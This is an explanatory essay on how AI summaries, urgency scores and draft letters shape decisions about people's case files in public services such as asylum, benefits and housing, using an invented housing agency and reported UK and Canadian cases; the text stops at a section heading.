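# Human oversight when AI drafts, ranks or prioritises people's case files

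## What AI does to a case file before anyone decides

A case file is the set of records an organisation holds about a person to make decisions about them, such as whether they get a benefit, a visa or a place to sleep, or whether they may work with children. Someone has to open the post, identify each document, read it, judge how urgent the matter is and reply. AI tools now do part of each of these tasks. Organisations that use them generally say that a member of staff still makes the decision. How far people can rely on that assurance depends on the tool and the office using it.

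Governments already use AI widely. Canada's government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that about 86% of those systems serve the government's own employees. In Britain, *Scribe and prejudice?*, a Global Government Forum article on note-taking in social work, reports that 85 local authorities used the same AI transcription tool in a single year.

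Public services use AI on case files mainly because of workload. More than 131,000 households in England were living in temporary accommodation in March 2025, a record, and housing officers spend much of their time drafting documents and looking for information, according to *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a post from the UK housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital. Applicants' own use of AI may add to the workload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted requests increasing demand on a public service. It reports that some German social courts blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. When staff cannot read every file, deciding which ones to read becomes as important as reading them.

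### An invented housing agency

In this invented example, a housing agency receives 10,000 applications for emergency support in one month. Of these, 1,000 are urgent, but nobody at the agency knows in advance which ones. Staff can review 2,000 files in full that month. An AI tool gives every application an urgency score, writes a summary of the file and drafts a reply.

With 2,000 reviews, enough for a fifth of the files, staff could check all 1,000 urgent files if they knew which ones they were. If they picked files at random, they would on average reach only 200 of the urgent ones. A score is appealing because it could help staff choose which files to review.

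One of the urgent files among the 10,000 is an application from a woman who writes, in Portuguese, that her landlord has locked her out. She attaches a tenancy agreement, bank statements, text messages and a letter from her doctor. On the letter's second page, the doctor mentions the insulin she keeps in a fridge she can no longer reach.

### From arrival to decision

The woman's application arrives as a bundle of scans, and the tool first identifies each document. Much of this work is clerical. *CMG Return Letters processing*, a record published by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a tool that extracts the address and reference number from returned letters. *Drafting support* means AI help with finding, arranging or wording material without changing the substance of the decision. One example is filing the woman's bank statements under "income".

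The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scans about 25,000 letters a day that fit none of its standard forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that sort these letters. One labels each letter with a theme, such as "change of address", so that staff can send it to the right team. The other produces a daily list of people who may be at risk, for instance from suicide or domestic abuse, and an analytics team checks the list before passing it on. Both tools classify letters, but being on the daily list can get someone help sooner.

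Translation is also usually clerical, but if the woman wrote that she was "locked out" and the AI translates this as "moved out", every later step will be based on the wrong fact.

The next step is the summary. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and it reported on the tool's trial in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the UK lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now has a summary tool too. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the service's own published record. The tool attaches a summary to a case when the caseworker first opens it. A team of about 16 handles some 1,200 cases a month, which Illingworth works out at three or four a day each. The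 service lists "undue reliance" on the summaries as a risk. Illingworth worries most about omission, because a summary can be faithful to every passage it draws on and still miss an entire page, which in the invented agency could be the one about insulin.

The order of reading matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency of the first figure or account a person sees to influence their later judgement. Suppose the agency's summary opens with "dispute with landlord over rent". The *reviewer*, the member of staff who considers the file and the AI output before a decision takes effect, may then read the text messages as a quarrel about money. Careful reading can still correct the mistake. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, gave a plausible second-hand account of a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it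 had "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the participant said, the person might not have got the right care plan.

The tool also scores the file. *Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so the tool is profiling the woman when it uses her income, age and wording to score her case 41 out of 100 for urgency. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a closely similar hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories using their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. The ICO treats the prediction of risk as profiling. Other scores concern the work more than the person. Canada's employment department uses machine learning to find employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would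 change nothing, presumably so that staff can skip them.

A score has little effect until somebody sorts files by it. *Ranking* means using a score or label to put files in order, or into bands such as red, amber and green. The woman's file, with 41 points, is in position 3,200, and staff will get through 2,000. This makes it a *low-ranked file*, one so far down the order that staff review it late, briefly or not at all.

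Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, uses a ranking with only two bands, flagged and unflagged, for the messages claimants send their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes how a model reads around 2 million of these messages a month and puts a red flag on any that may point to a risk of harm. The model matches words and phrases, gives each a weight, and flags the message if the result passes a threshold. In 2024 it flagged 79.7% of the urgent messages (its recall), so it missed about one in five. Of the messages it flagged, 15.3% were urgent (its precision), a low figure that DWP expects because urgent messages are so rare. The model was trained on flags from staff who had flagged only messages containing particular keywords, so some urgent messages may have been labelled non-urgent in the training data.

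DWP has sensible answers to some of these concerns. Case managers can add or remove flags, they still review unflagged messages as part of their normal work, and the manual flagging that the model replaced took more than 24 hours. A message that the model fails to flag probably just gets a slower reply. The consequences are more serious at the invented agency, where 8,000 applicants will get no full review this month.

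*Decision influence* is an AI output's effect on what an organisation decides about a person, when it decides, or whether anyone looks at the file. The woman's 41 points have decision influence even though nobody has refused her anything.

Some tools also recommend a course of action. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, has one that proposes its officers' next steps. The London borough of Newham has built a prototype for allocating temporary accommodation, and the borough's AI lead told Inside Housing that work that took caseworkers over three hours now takes just under three seconds. If a reviewer then spends ten minutes checking the result, that check is nearly all the remaining work, and a busy office will be tempted to shorten it.

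Two more terms describe how a reviewer responds to a recommendation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and to discount evidence against it. A reviewer shows this bias if they read about the insulin but still send the standard reply because the tool marked the file "not urgent". Participants in *Fault Lines* had seen public servants trust AI outputs without much reflection. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI output, such as moving the woman's file to the top despite its score.

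Even the lack of a recommendation can influence the person deciding a case. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has tools that can approve some applications but cannot refuse any or recommend a refusal. According to its briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automated approval as a reason to refuse an application. This training suggests that some officers might otherwise do so.

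The letter comes last. MHCLG Digital spent three months with councils testing a prototype that drafts a housing plan from an officer's assessment conversation with a homeless person. Officers review, edit and approve the draft before anyone uses it. Officers normally gather evidence, assess eligibility, decide what duty the council owes and then write the plan, so a draft that comes after the duty decision has little chance to alter that decision. But the prototype also answers officers' questions about a case from the notes and transcripts, and an officer could ask one before deciding anything.

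### Why a tool's label does not settle the matter

How much the agency's summary affects a decision depends on how the reviewer uses it. A reviewer might read all the woman's documents, decide that she needs a room tonight, and paste the summary into the case notes to save typing. The summary is then drafting support. With five minutes per file, the reviewer might instead read the summary first and open the documents only if something looks odd, so the same text becomes nearly everything the reviewer knows about her. The score's role also depends on its use. A manager might add up the scores to estimate how many rooms the agency will need next month, or a team leader might hand out the top 2,000 files and leave the rest.

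Descriptions of real tools seldom explain what the AI does to a case file before anyone decides. In the Home Office's parliamentary answer *Asylum* (April 2026), the minister Alex Norris called the asylum summary tool "an aid to case working" and said that decision-makers must read all the evidence. Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* reports him as saying that AI makes no asylum decisions but provides information that "further informs outcomes". EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a legal opinion that the Home Office's tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index existing material.

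These statements are compatible, because Norris is talking about who decides and the lawyers are talking about the material that person works from. The lawyers have much less to worry about if decision-makers read the whole transcript before the summary. But if they are busy and read the summary first, the rule about reading everything protects applicants less than it appears to.

DWP likewise states that its letter scanner neither makes nor influences decisions on benefit entitlement, and this may well be right. But the scanner is meant to get some people help sooner, so it influences decisions about timing, which is probably a good thing. Influence becomes a problem when an organisation does not know that a tool has it, and so nobody checks. The UK government already uses influence as a test for its public register, where central bodies must publish a record of any tool that deals directly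 with the public or "significantly influences decisions made about people", with narrow exemptions.

Data protection law separately defines *solely automated decisions*, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains as those with no meaningful human involvement. Whether the rules on these decisions apply also depends on the workflow. The ICO thinks that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will in most cases fall outside the rules, because the summary is unlikely to have a serious effect on anyone. A summary of an asylum interview, however, could seriously affect the applicant.

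Whether a decision is automated can differ even between two files in the same office. Binns and Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that a process with several stages may be automated for some people even where human input is generally adequate. When a manager at the housing agency says "our staff review the cases", that is true for only 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants.

A public register may not show outsiders how officials use a system's output. Canada's border agency has a system that produces ranked matches and security flags, but Das and colleagues could not tell from its register entry whether officers treat a flag as advice, a compulsory trigger for screening or a rule of thumb. They studied the register and did not watch officers at work, so actual practice may be better or worse than the entry suggests.

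Describing an AI tool as clerical does not guarantee that an officer will catch its errors. Canada's immigration department refused an application from a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter listed her duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report relayed in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. She had never done such work or claimed to, The Gleaner (2026) adds. In the same letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI, but said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The department's stated rule is that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. By all these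 descriptions the tool was clerical, but the invented duties still got past the officer and into the refusal.

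## Tracing how a draft or summary affects the decision

The health scientist refused by Canada's immigration department could see the invented job duties because they were in her refusal letter. Most of the ways an AI text can change a decision are harder to spot. A summary can omit a fact, present one side of a dispute as settled, or change the emphasis. The order of its paragraphs can determine which issue the reviewer considers first. A draft letter can give reasons the reviewer had not reached, and a busy reviewer may read either text instead of the file. To trace the effect, someone has to compare the AI text with the source and ask whether a different text would have led to a different decision.

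### A missing fact

Suppose the invented housing agency offers a room the same night to anyone who has lost their home and has an urgent medical need they cannot meet where they are staying. Everyone else gets an appointment within ten working days. Here is a sound summary of the file of the woman whose landlord has locked her out:

> The applicant reports that her landlord changed the locks on Monday. Her tenancy runs until March. She is sleeping on a friend's sofa. Her doctor confirms that she has diabetes and that her insulin is in the flat, where she cannot reach it.

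And here is the same summary with one omission:

> The applicant reports that her landlord changed the locks on Monday. Her tenancy runs until March. She is sleeping on a friend's sofa. Her doctor confirms that she has diabetes.

A reviewer who reads the full version books the woman a room for tonight, while one who reads the shorter version offers her an appointment next week. Every sentence in the shorter version is true, but nothing in it prompts the reviewer to ask where she keeps her insulin, though someone who knows about diabetes might ask anyway.

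Checks on accuracy can miss this kind of error, as the Disclosure and Barring Service's summary tool illustrates. Each point in a summary cites its source document, according to the record that Illingworth quotes. One AI model searches the documents for relevant passages, another writes captions for images, and a third writes the summary. Automated checks then test whether each statement follows from the evidence and stays within the retrieved passages. Neither check tests whether the search retrieved the right passages, so neither would detect the missing page that worries Illingworth, and every citation would still work.

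The caseworkers use these summaries at triage, the first look at a referral. If the service is inclined to bar someone, it sends them a letter with the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a false allegation has some chance of coming to light. If the summary misses a page and the caseworker closes the referral as a result, the error is probably much less likely to be found, because the person referred, who has the most reason to read the file closely, never receives a letter.

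The service tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth reports that it has published no accuracy figure. At 1,200 referrals a month, 140 cases are less than four days' work. If the tool dropped a crucial page in one file in a hundred, a test of this size would include one or two such files on average, and the testers would notice only if they read those files in full.

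The service's remedies for over-reliance include training, management oversight and a mandatory review of the source material. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. But the service's position is more believable than this objection suggests, because each caseworker handles only three or four cases a day. If triage is their whole job, they have roughly two hours per case, which is enough to read many files properly. The five minutes allowed in the invented agency would not be.

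### Disputes, emphasis and order

In the woman's text messages, her landlord writes that she owes two months' rent and agreed to leave, and she replies that she agreed to nothing. Suppose the AI summary reads, "The applicant left the property after falling into arrears." If the agency gives people who left by choice a lower priority, the reviewer is supposed to decide whether she did, but the summary already implies that she did. A fair summary would attribute each version to the person who gave it.

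Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, describes the same problem in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. A generated summary can hide hesitation, turn uncertainty into confident administrative language or merge two accounts into one. The record can then mislead people even if it contains no false facts. Johari (2026) makes a related criticism of the Home Office's asylum summaries, which is that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account without showing the decision-maker where it departs from the source. That could matter a good deal in an asylum claim, where an official may have to judge whether someone was unsure of a date or contradicted themselves.

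Changes of emphasis are harder to see in a single file, but a researcher can measure them across many. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions, each 200 to 500 words long, of the needs of older people in a London borough. Rickman copied each description and swapped the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same reduced mobility, creating 617 matched pairs. Four AI language models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

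Rickman applied a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if the probability of each possible output stays the same when only the person's gender changes. Rickman compared the tone of the summaries and how often they used individual words and words on themes such as health and appearance. Since the source texts in each pair differed only by gender, consistent differences between the summaries had to come from the model.

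Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of these measures, but Google's Gemma did. Its summaries focused more on physical and mental health when the person was a man, described men's conditions more directly, and played down women's needs more often. The summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Because councils allocate care by need, a bleaker description may get someone more help.

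Rickman did not test whether social workers would have offered different care after reading these summaries. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the tools a council uses now. An organisation can still use the method on its current tool by changing one attribute in its own records, running the tool on both versions and comparing the results. It should also check that its measures are reliable, because Rickman had to discard one tone-scoring model that gave different scores to texts that were identical apart from gender.

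The order of information in a summary matters most when the reader has little time. If the housing agency's template always puts income and rent first and health last, a reviewer may form a view of the woman's case before reaching her diabetes. This is anchoring again, caused here by the template's design. The agency could change the order for all 10,000 applicants in an afternoon, for better or worse, and probably nobody would record it as a change to how the agency makes decisions.

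### Reasons the reviewer had not reached

The housing tool also drafts a reply. Suppose it writes, "We cannot offer you a room tonight because you have somewhere to stay," before the reviewer has considered whether a friend's sofa counts as somewhere to stay. The draft already gives a decision and a reason, so the reviewer may check only whether the letter reads well.

Experiments suggest that AI writing assistants can change what people think as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran an online experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI assistant configured to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions participants expressed and their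 answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text that suggests one word at a time, cites earlier evidence that paragraph-length suggestions have more influence on users' opinions, and a complete draft letter is longer still. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people writing with AI move from generating ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. For a caseworker, that would mean starting by looking for faults in the letter instead of looking for an answer in the file.

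It is unclear how far these findings apply to casework. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment gave opinions about social media, with no case file to consult, no rules to apply and no professional duty to get the answer right. Trained staff may be better at resisting a bad suggestion, but they may also be more tired, and a draft on official letterhead may carry more authority than a suggestion in a text box.

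There is less evidence on professionals who edit AI drafts. Hopkins mentions a 2025 study of physicians using tools that turn consultations into draft notes. The physicians had largely negative views of the notes' accuracy and style, and complained particularly about their length and the amount of editing they needed. This suggests that at least some professionals read drafts critically. But a doctor who shortens a note and corrects its style may still accept its account of the patient. Measuring how a draft affects decisions would require comparing the decisions professionals make with and without one.

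AI help can also affect whoever reads the text next. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how this help changes readers' perceptions of a writer and the writer's views. If an AI tool tidies a social worker's tentative case note, a manager might read it as a firm professional opinion, even if the social worker approved every word.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

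In 2024 the Home Office piloted its asylum summary tool in two decision-making units, in two phases of eight weeks each. The tool summarises transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and it warns that they may not represent the rest. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

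On average, those with the tool reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The department's quality assessors looked at a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. They attributed none of the failures they found to the tool. None of the 11 users the researchers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decision.

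These results are encouraging, but they apply only to summaries that had already passed a human check. Technical specialists read every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot suggests that decent summaries do little harm, but it cannot show what happens when a bad one reaches a caseworker. The interviews add little here, since people often cannot tell what has influenced them.

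The pilot's user survey was also small, with only 26 respondents. The Home Office reported that 23% of users, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. About 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only about 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information.

On 20 April 2026 the Home Office told Parliament that it had not yet put the tool into operation. A week later it gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Specialists no longer read every summary. Between April and July they checked 203, which Open Rights Group estimates was 0.3% of the total. This is a rough estimate based on the department's caseload of about 17,500 asylum cases a month, because the department has not disclosed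 how many summaries the tool produced.

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published counts don't explain the other 19. Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review. Of the 56 summaries in that review, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) clarifies what "failed" means by quoting the department's explanation from September. A summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score does not fail a summary.

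Illingworth's conclusion that an omission cannot cause a summary to fail is slightly too strong. A specialist could fail a summary after deciding that a large gap made it useless for orientation. But a summary that explains a claim well in general terms could pass even if it omits one decisive fact. The housing summary that leaves out the insulin would probably pass, since it gives a good idea of what the case is about.

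The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often decisions were wrong or statements were false. Some of the 45 failed summaries may have been accurate but unhelpful, and some of the 139 that passed may have lacked something important. Open Rights Group calls the failure rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, although it also found the procedure for failing a summary unclear. The comparison is shaky because the pilot's specialists looked for inaccurate or missing information, while the later ones applied a different test. The more worrying change is that the pilot's specialists removed the summaries they rejected before anyone used them, whereas nearly all summaries now reach caseworkers without a specialist having read them.

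More evidence may come soon. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate found last year that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections.

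### Whether access to the source file is enough

There is a good case for AI summaries. Care records often span decades, as Rickman notes, and practitioners cannot realistically read all of them. Some people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know important details in the records. Rickman also cites evidence that language models can summarise healthcare records accurately, and sometimes better than people. Hopkins, who is wary of AI drafts, accepts that well-designed tools can reduce delay and improve consistency.

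A fair test of a summary tool compares it with what a reviewer would notice in the same time without it. A caseworker with five minutes and a thick bundle of scans could easily miss a mention of insulin on the second page of a doctor's letter, and might learn about it only from a summary. However, different caseworkers miss different things, while a tool that tends to skip the second pages of letters may do so in every file it processes.

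Time saved on one task may not speed up the whole process either. Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group found the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and other factors affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slowed the process, but any gain from the 23 minutes saved is not visible in them.

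Organisations usually respond to worries about summaries by pointing out that the source file is still available. The Home Office requires decision-makers to read all the evidence and uses a quality assurance framework to check whether they considered every document submitted. Whether they catch a summary's errors depends on how much time they have, how easily they can find the relevant page, and whether they have a reason to look.

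Illingworth argues that the Home Office's time saving undermines this defence. The department measured the 23-minute saving in time spent reading transcripts, so in Illingworth's view staff save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows what a case is about can read the transcript faster, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. Spending 49 minutes on a transcript is also hard to reconcile with ignoring it. However, the pilot relied on staff's own reports of their reading times and did not record which pages they read, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from reading faster and how much from skipping pages.

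Some people interviewed about the pilot said they saved very little time because the summary did not give references to the transcript. Presumably they were searching the transcript to verify what they had read, which suggests that checking uses up some of the time saved. The Home Office had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and said it could revisit that choice.

References like those the Disclosure and Barring Service uses would let a reviewer check a statement against its source in seconds, but they would be little help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no reference to follow. The housing agency could partly fix this by also listing for the reviewer the documents and pages that the summary does not cite. A reviewer who saw "doctor's letter, page 2" on that list would have a reason to read that page.

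Access to the source also protects people less as a case moves on. Hopkins warns that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to treat it as the starting point. Corrections usually go unrecorded, so an organisation may not be able to tell a reliable tool from one whose mistakes staff keep fixing. According to Illingworth, the Home Office's inbox for caseworkers to report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Over the same period, specialists failed 45 summaries in a sample of only 203. The inbox reports don't show whether caseworkers were correcting errors without reporting them or not noticing them.

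The person a file describes is often best placed to notice an omission. But according to Open Rights Group, asylum applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews, and nobody tells them that the Home Office has used AI.

### Questions for judging a draft

The questions below help distinguish AI assistance with wording from reasoning that the AI supplied. A manager or auditor can ask them about a sample of finished files if the organisation has kept the original AI drafts. Hopkins recommends keeping these drafts wherever a record may affect someone's rights, services, benefits, care or legal status.

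- Did the reviewer decide, and write down why, before seeing the draft? If so, the draft cannot have supplied those reasons, although an AI summary may have influenced the reviewer earlier.
- Does the finished text contain a fact or reason that is missing from the reviewer's own notes? If it does, the AI probably contributed more than wording, and someone should find out where the addition came from.
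- Where people disagree, does the text make clear who claims what? "She left after falling into arrears" fails this test if the woman denies leaving by choice.
- Which sentences would change the outcome if they were absent or different? The reviewer should be able to point to a page in the source for each of them.
- Which documents does the summary not use, and does any of them bear on the decision? This is the question most likely to turn up the insulin.
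- Can the reviewer explain the decision with the draft closed? Someone who can only repeat its phrases may have adopted its reasoning without examining it.
- What did the reviewer change? Many substantive corrections suggest a weak tool and an attentive reviewer. An absence of corrections is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the draft was good or that nobody checked it.

Suppose the housing reviewer reads the file and writes, "Locked out, insulin in flat, room tonight." The AI tool turns this note into a polite letter with the address of the room. The reviewer supplied the facts and the reason, so the tool helped only with wording. Now suppose the reviewer writes no note and approves a letter refusing the woman a room because she has a friend's sofa. Here the AI supplied the reasoning, even if the refusal was correct.

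## Tracing how a ranking affects who is reviewed and what happens to them

Someone checking an AI draft can compare it with the file, but the file doesn't show how a ranking affected the case. The application from the woman whose landlord has locked her out contains the same documents at position 3,200 as at position 32. An auditor therefore has to look at how staff treat files in different positions. Position can affect whether anyone reviews a file, how soon, how long they spend on it and what they expect to find. It also affects what the organisation learns, because only reviewed files produce results.

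### Who gets a review

The invented housing agency has 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 are urgent, and staff can review 2,000. Suppose the 2,000 files with the highest urgency scores include 700 of the urgent ones. The agency could instead choose 2,000 files by lottery.

| | Lottery | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent files reviewed | about 200 | 700 |
| Urgent files missed | about 800 | 300 |
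| Urgent share of the files reviewed | about 10% | 35% |
| The locked-out woman's chance of a review | 20% | 0% |

For the same amount of work, reviewers find 500 more urgent files with the ranking than with the lottery. An agency that dropped the ranking because it misses 300 urgent files would help far fewer people.

Still, those 300 applicants get no review, however careful the reviewers are. Better training or a second reader could help the agency decide correctly about the 700, but to reach any of the 300 it would have to review more files or score them more accurately. The lottery would have given each of the 300 a one-in-five chance of review, reaching about 60 of them. The 300 may also have something in common. If the tool translates Portuguese badly, for example, it will pass over Portuguese speakers every month, whereas a lottery would miss applicants at random.

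The same reasoning applies to decisions that go against people. Suppose an organisation can cut someone's benefit only after a member of staff has reviewed the claim. Then, for any claimant:

P(adverse) = P(reviewed) × P(adverse given review)

The chance of a cut is the chance of a review multiplied by the chance that a review ends in a cut. Here, cuts happen only after a review, so the formula needs no second term for cuts made without one.

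For example, two claimants might have equally sound files, but the ranking gives the first a 50% chance of review and the second a 5% chance. Reviewers never see a score, and they cut 10% of the claims like these that they review. The claimants' chances of a cut are therefore 5% and 0.5%. The first is ten times as likely to lose money, even though every reviewer works independently and would treat both claimants alike. An assurance that staff make up their own minds is about the chance of a cut once a claim is reviewed, and by then the ranking has already changed the chance of review.

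Two equally sound claims can get different scores because the tool also uses other facts about the claimant. In Britain, an automated system looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. According to *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, from the legal charity Public Law Project, the system discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities.

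In a letter to MPs, DWP credits its machine learning model for advances with directly saving less than £5 million in three years. The model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then reviewed and rejected. DWP therefore treats selection as having an effect, even though staff made each decision. That seems fair, since staff would presumably have looked closely at far fewer of these requests without the model.

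Strydom (2026), who advises New Zealand employers, argues in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* that screening someone out is the same decision as rejecting their case, made earlier and less visibly. This is right when nobody will look at the file again. When a low rank only delays the review, the harm depends on how long the person waits.

### Waiting and reading time

The housing agency reviews 2,000 files a month, so about 1,200 of the files ranked above the woman's, at position 3,200, will be left over from the first month. Another 10,000 applications will then arrive. If their scores are spread like those of the first batch, about 3,200 of them will also rank above hers, moving her to about position 4,400, and a month later to about 5,600. Without new applications, staff would have reached her file in the third week of the second month. Although no one will refuse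 her application, staff will never reach it unless someone corrects her score, the agency adds points for time spent waiting, or the workload falls.

Waiting does most harm when the person has a deadline. Strydom imagines a caller to a law firm who lost their job 80 days ago. New Zealand law gives employees 90 days to raise most grievances about a dismissal, but the firm's AI intake assistant screens out the caller for not fitting its criteria, and no lawyer hears about them. A lawyer who read the enquiry the following month might be too late even if they judged it correctly, because after the 90 days the caller can proceed only with the employer's consent or permission from the employment authority.

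A ranking can also shorten waits. New Zealand's public injury insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has long used a predictive tool to help choose which injured people staff should telephone first to offer help. ACC's *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster* reports that the average time to set up weekly compensation fell from 11 days in June 2014 to 7 in June 2017, after ACC introduced the tool. Other changes at ACC may have contributed. A high rank brought these clients a helpful phone call, but most people would rather rank low when a review checks whether they should keep a payment. An auditor therefore needs to know what happens to the people ranked highest before judging a ranking.

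Position can also affect how carefully staff read. At five minutes a file, the housing agency's 2,000 reviews take 10,000 minutes. Suppose a team leader puts the top 500 files in a red band and allows 11 minutes for each, leaving three minutes for each of the other 1,500. The total time is the same, and the agency can still report 2,000 reviews. But an urgent file at position 600 now gets three minutes instead of five, and a reviewer could easily miss the second page of a doctor's letter. Coloured bands make it easy to ration staff time this way, both in housing and in recruitment, where the ICO gives the example of software that sorts applicants into red, amber and green.

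Spending more time looking for mistakes in a benefit claim puts the claimant at a disadvantage. An official who spends an hour on a claim will probably find more mistakes than one who spends ten minutes on an equally good claim. If officials spend an hour on each flagged claim and ten minutes on each of the others, the flagged claims will look worse, partly because officials checked them more closely.

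### What a flag leads the reviewer to expect

A flag is evidence, so a reviewer can reasonably give it some weight. In the housing example, a file from the top 2,000 is three and a half times as likely to be urgent as a file picked at random.

The reviewer and the tool often use the same documents, so the reviewer can count one fact twice. Suppose a tool flags a benefit claim because of an unexplained deposit in a bank statement. The reviewer finds the deposit, remembers that the tool flagged the claim, and feels surer that something is wrong. The wording of the flag can add to this effect if it suggests a conclusion, such as "likely overpayment", instead of only pointing to the evidence, as "Check the March deposit" does.

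One remedy is to hide the score from caseworkers. Foxglove, a British organisation that campaigns against unfair uses of technology, spent three years investigating the DWP's benefit fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a caseworker reviews every case the algorithm refers and does not see the case's risk score. The investigators could not prove that the algorithm makes any decisions about claims.

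Hiding the score probably helps, but a caseworker who knows that only high-scoring claims reach the queue may still expect to find a problem. An organisation could weaken this expectation by mixing in some randomly chosen claims without marking them. The caseworker would then know that any claim might be there by chance.

Selection affects the first factor in the formula, the chance that a claimant is reviewed. The reviewer's expectations and reading time affect the second, the chance of an adverse decision given a review. A ranking can change both, and the effects multiply. If it doubles a claimant's chance of review and its flags raise the chance of a cut after review from 10% to 15%, the claimant is three times as likely to lose money.

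### What the organisation learns

At the end of the month, the housing agency knows that 700 of the 2,000 top-ranked files it reviewed, or 35%, were urgent. It does not know about the 300 urgent files it did not review, so it cannot work out that the top-ranked files included only 70% of the urgent ones. A manager looking at these results would see a tool that performs three or four times better than chance, but would not see the locked-out woman's case.

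The gap can grow if the agency uses its results to improve the score. Nobody has recorded whether the woman's application was urgent. If the developers treat every unreviewed file as not urgent, the updated tool will give applications like hers even fewer points. DWP's model for urgent journal messages, which was trained on keyword-based flags, may have a milder form of this problem.

Feedback can also make one group of people look worse than another. Suppose an organisation pays two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. Staff review 2,000 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second, so they find about 100 errors and 50 errors respectively. Someone who counts only the errors will think the first group is twice as risky and may have staff review it even more. Dividing the errors by the number of reviews gives an error rate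 of about 5% for both groups.

Reviewers can learn about the files a ranking did not choose by reviewing some of them. DWP did this for its advances model by comparing it with a randomised control group, and found the model around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The invented housing score had a similar advantage over a lottery, so a gain of that size is realistic. But the figure is an average over all claimants, and a model can achieve it while treating some groups unfairly, which is Public Law Project's complaint about the advances system.

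### New Zealand's injury claims

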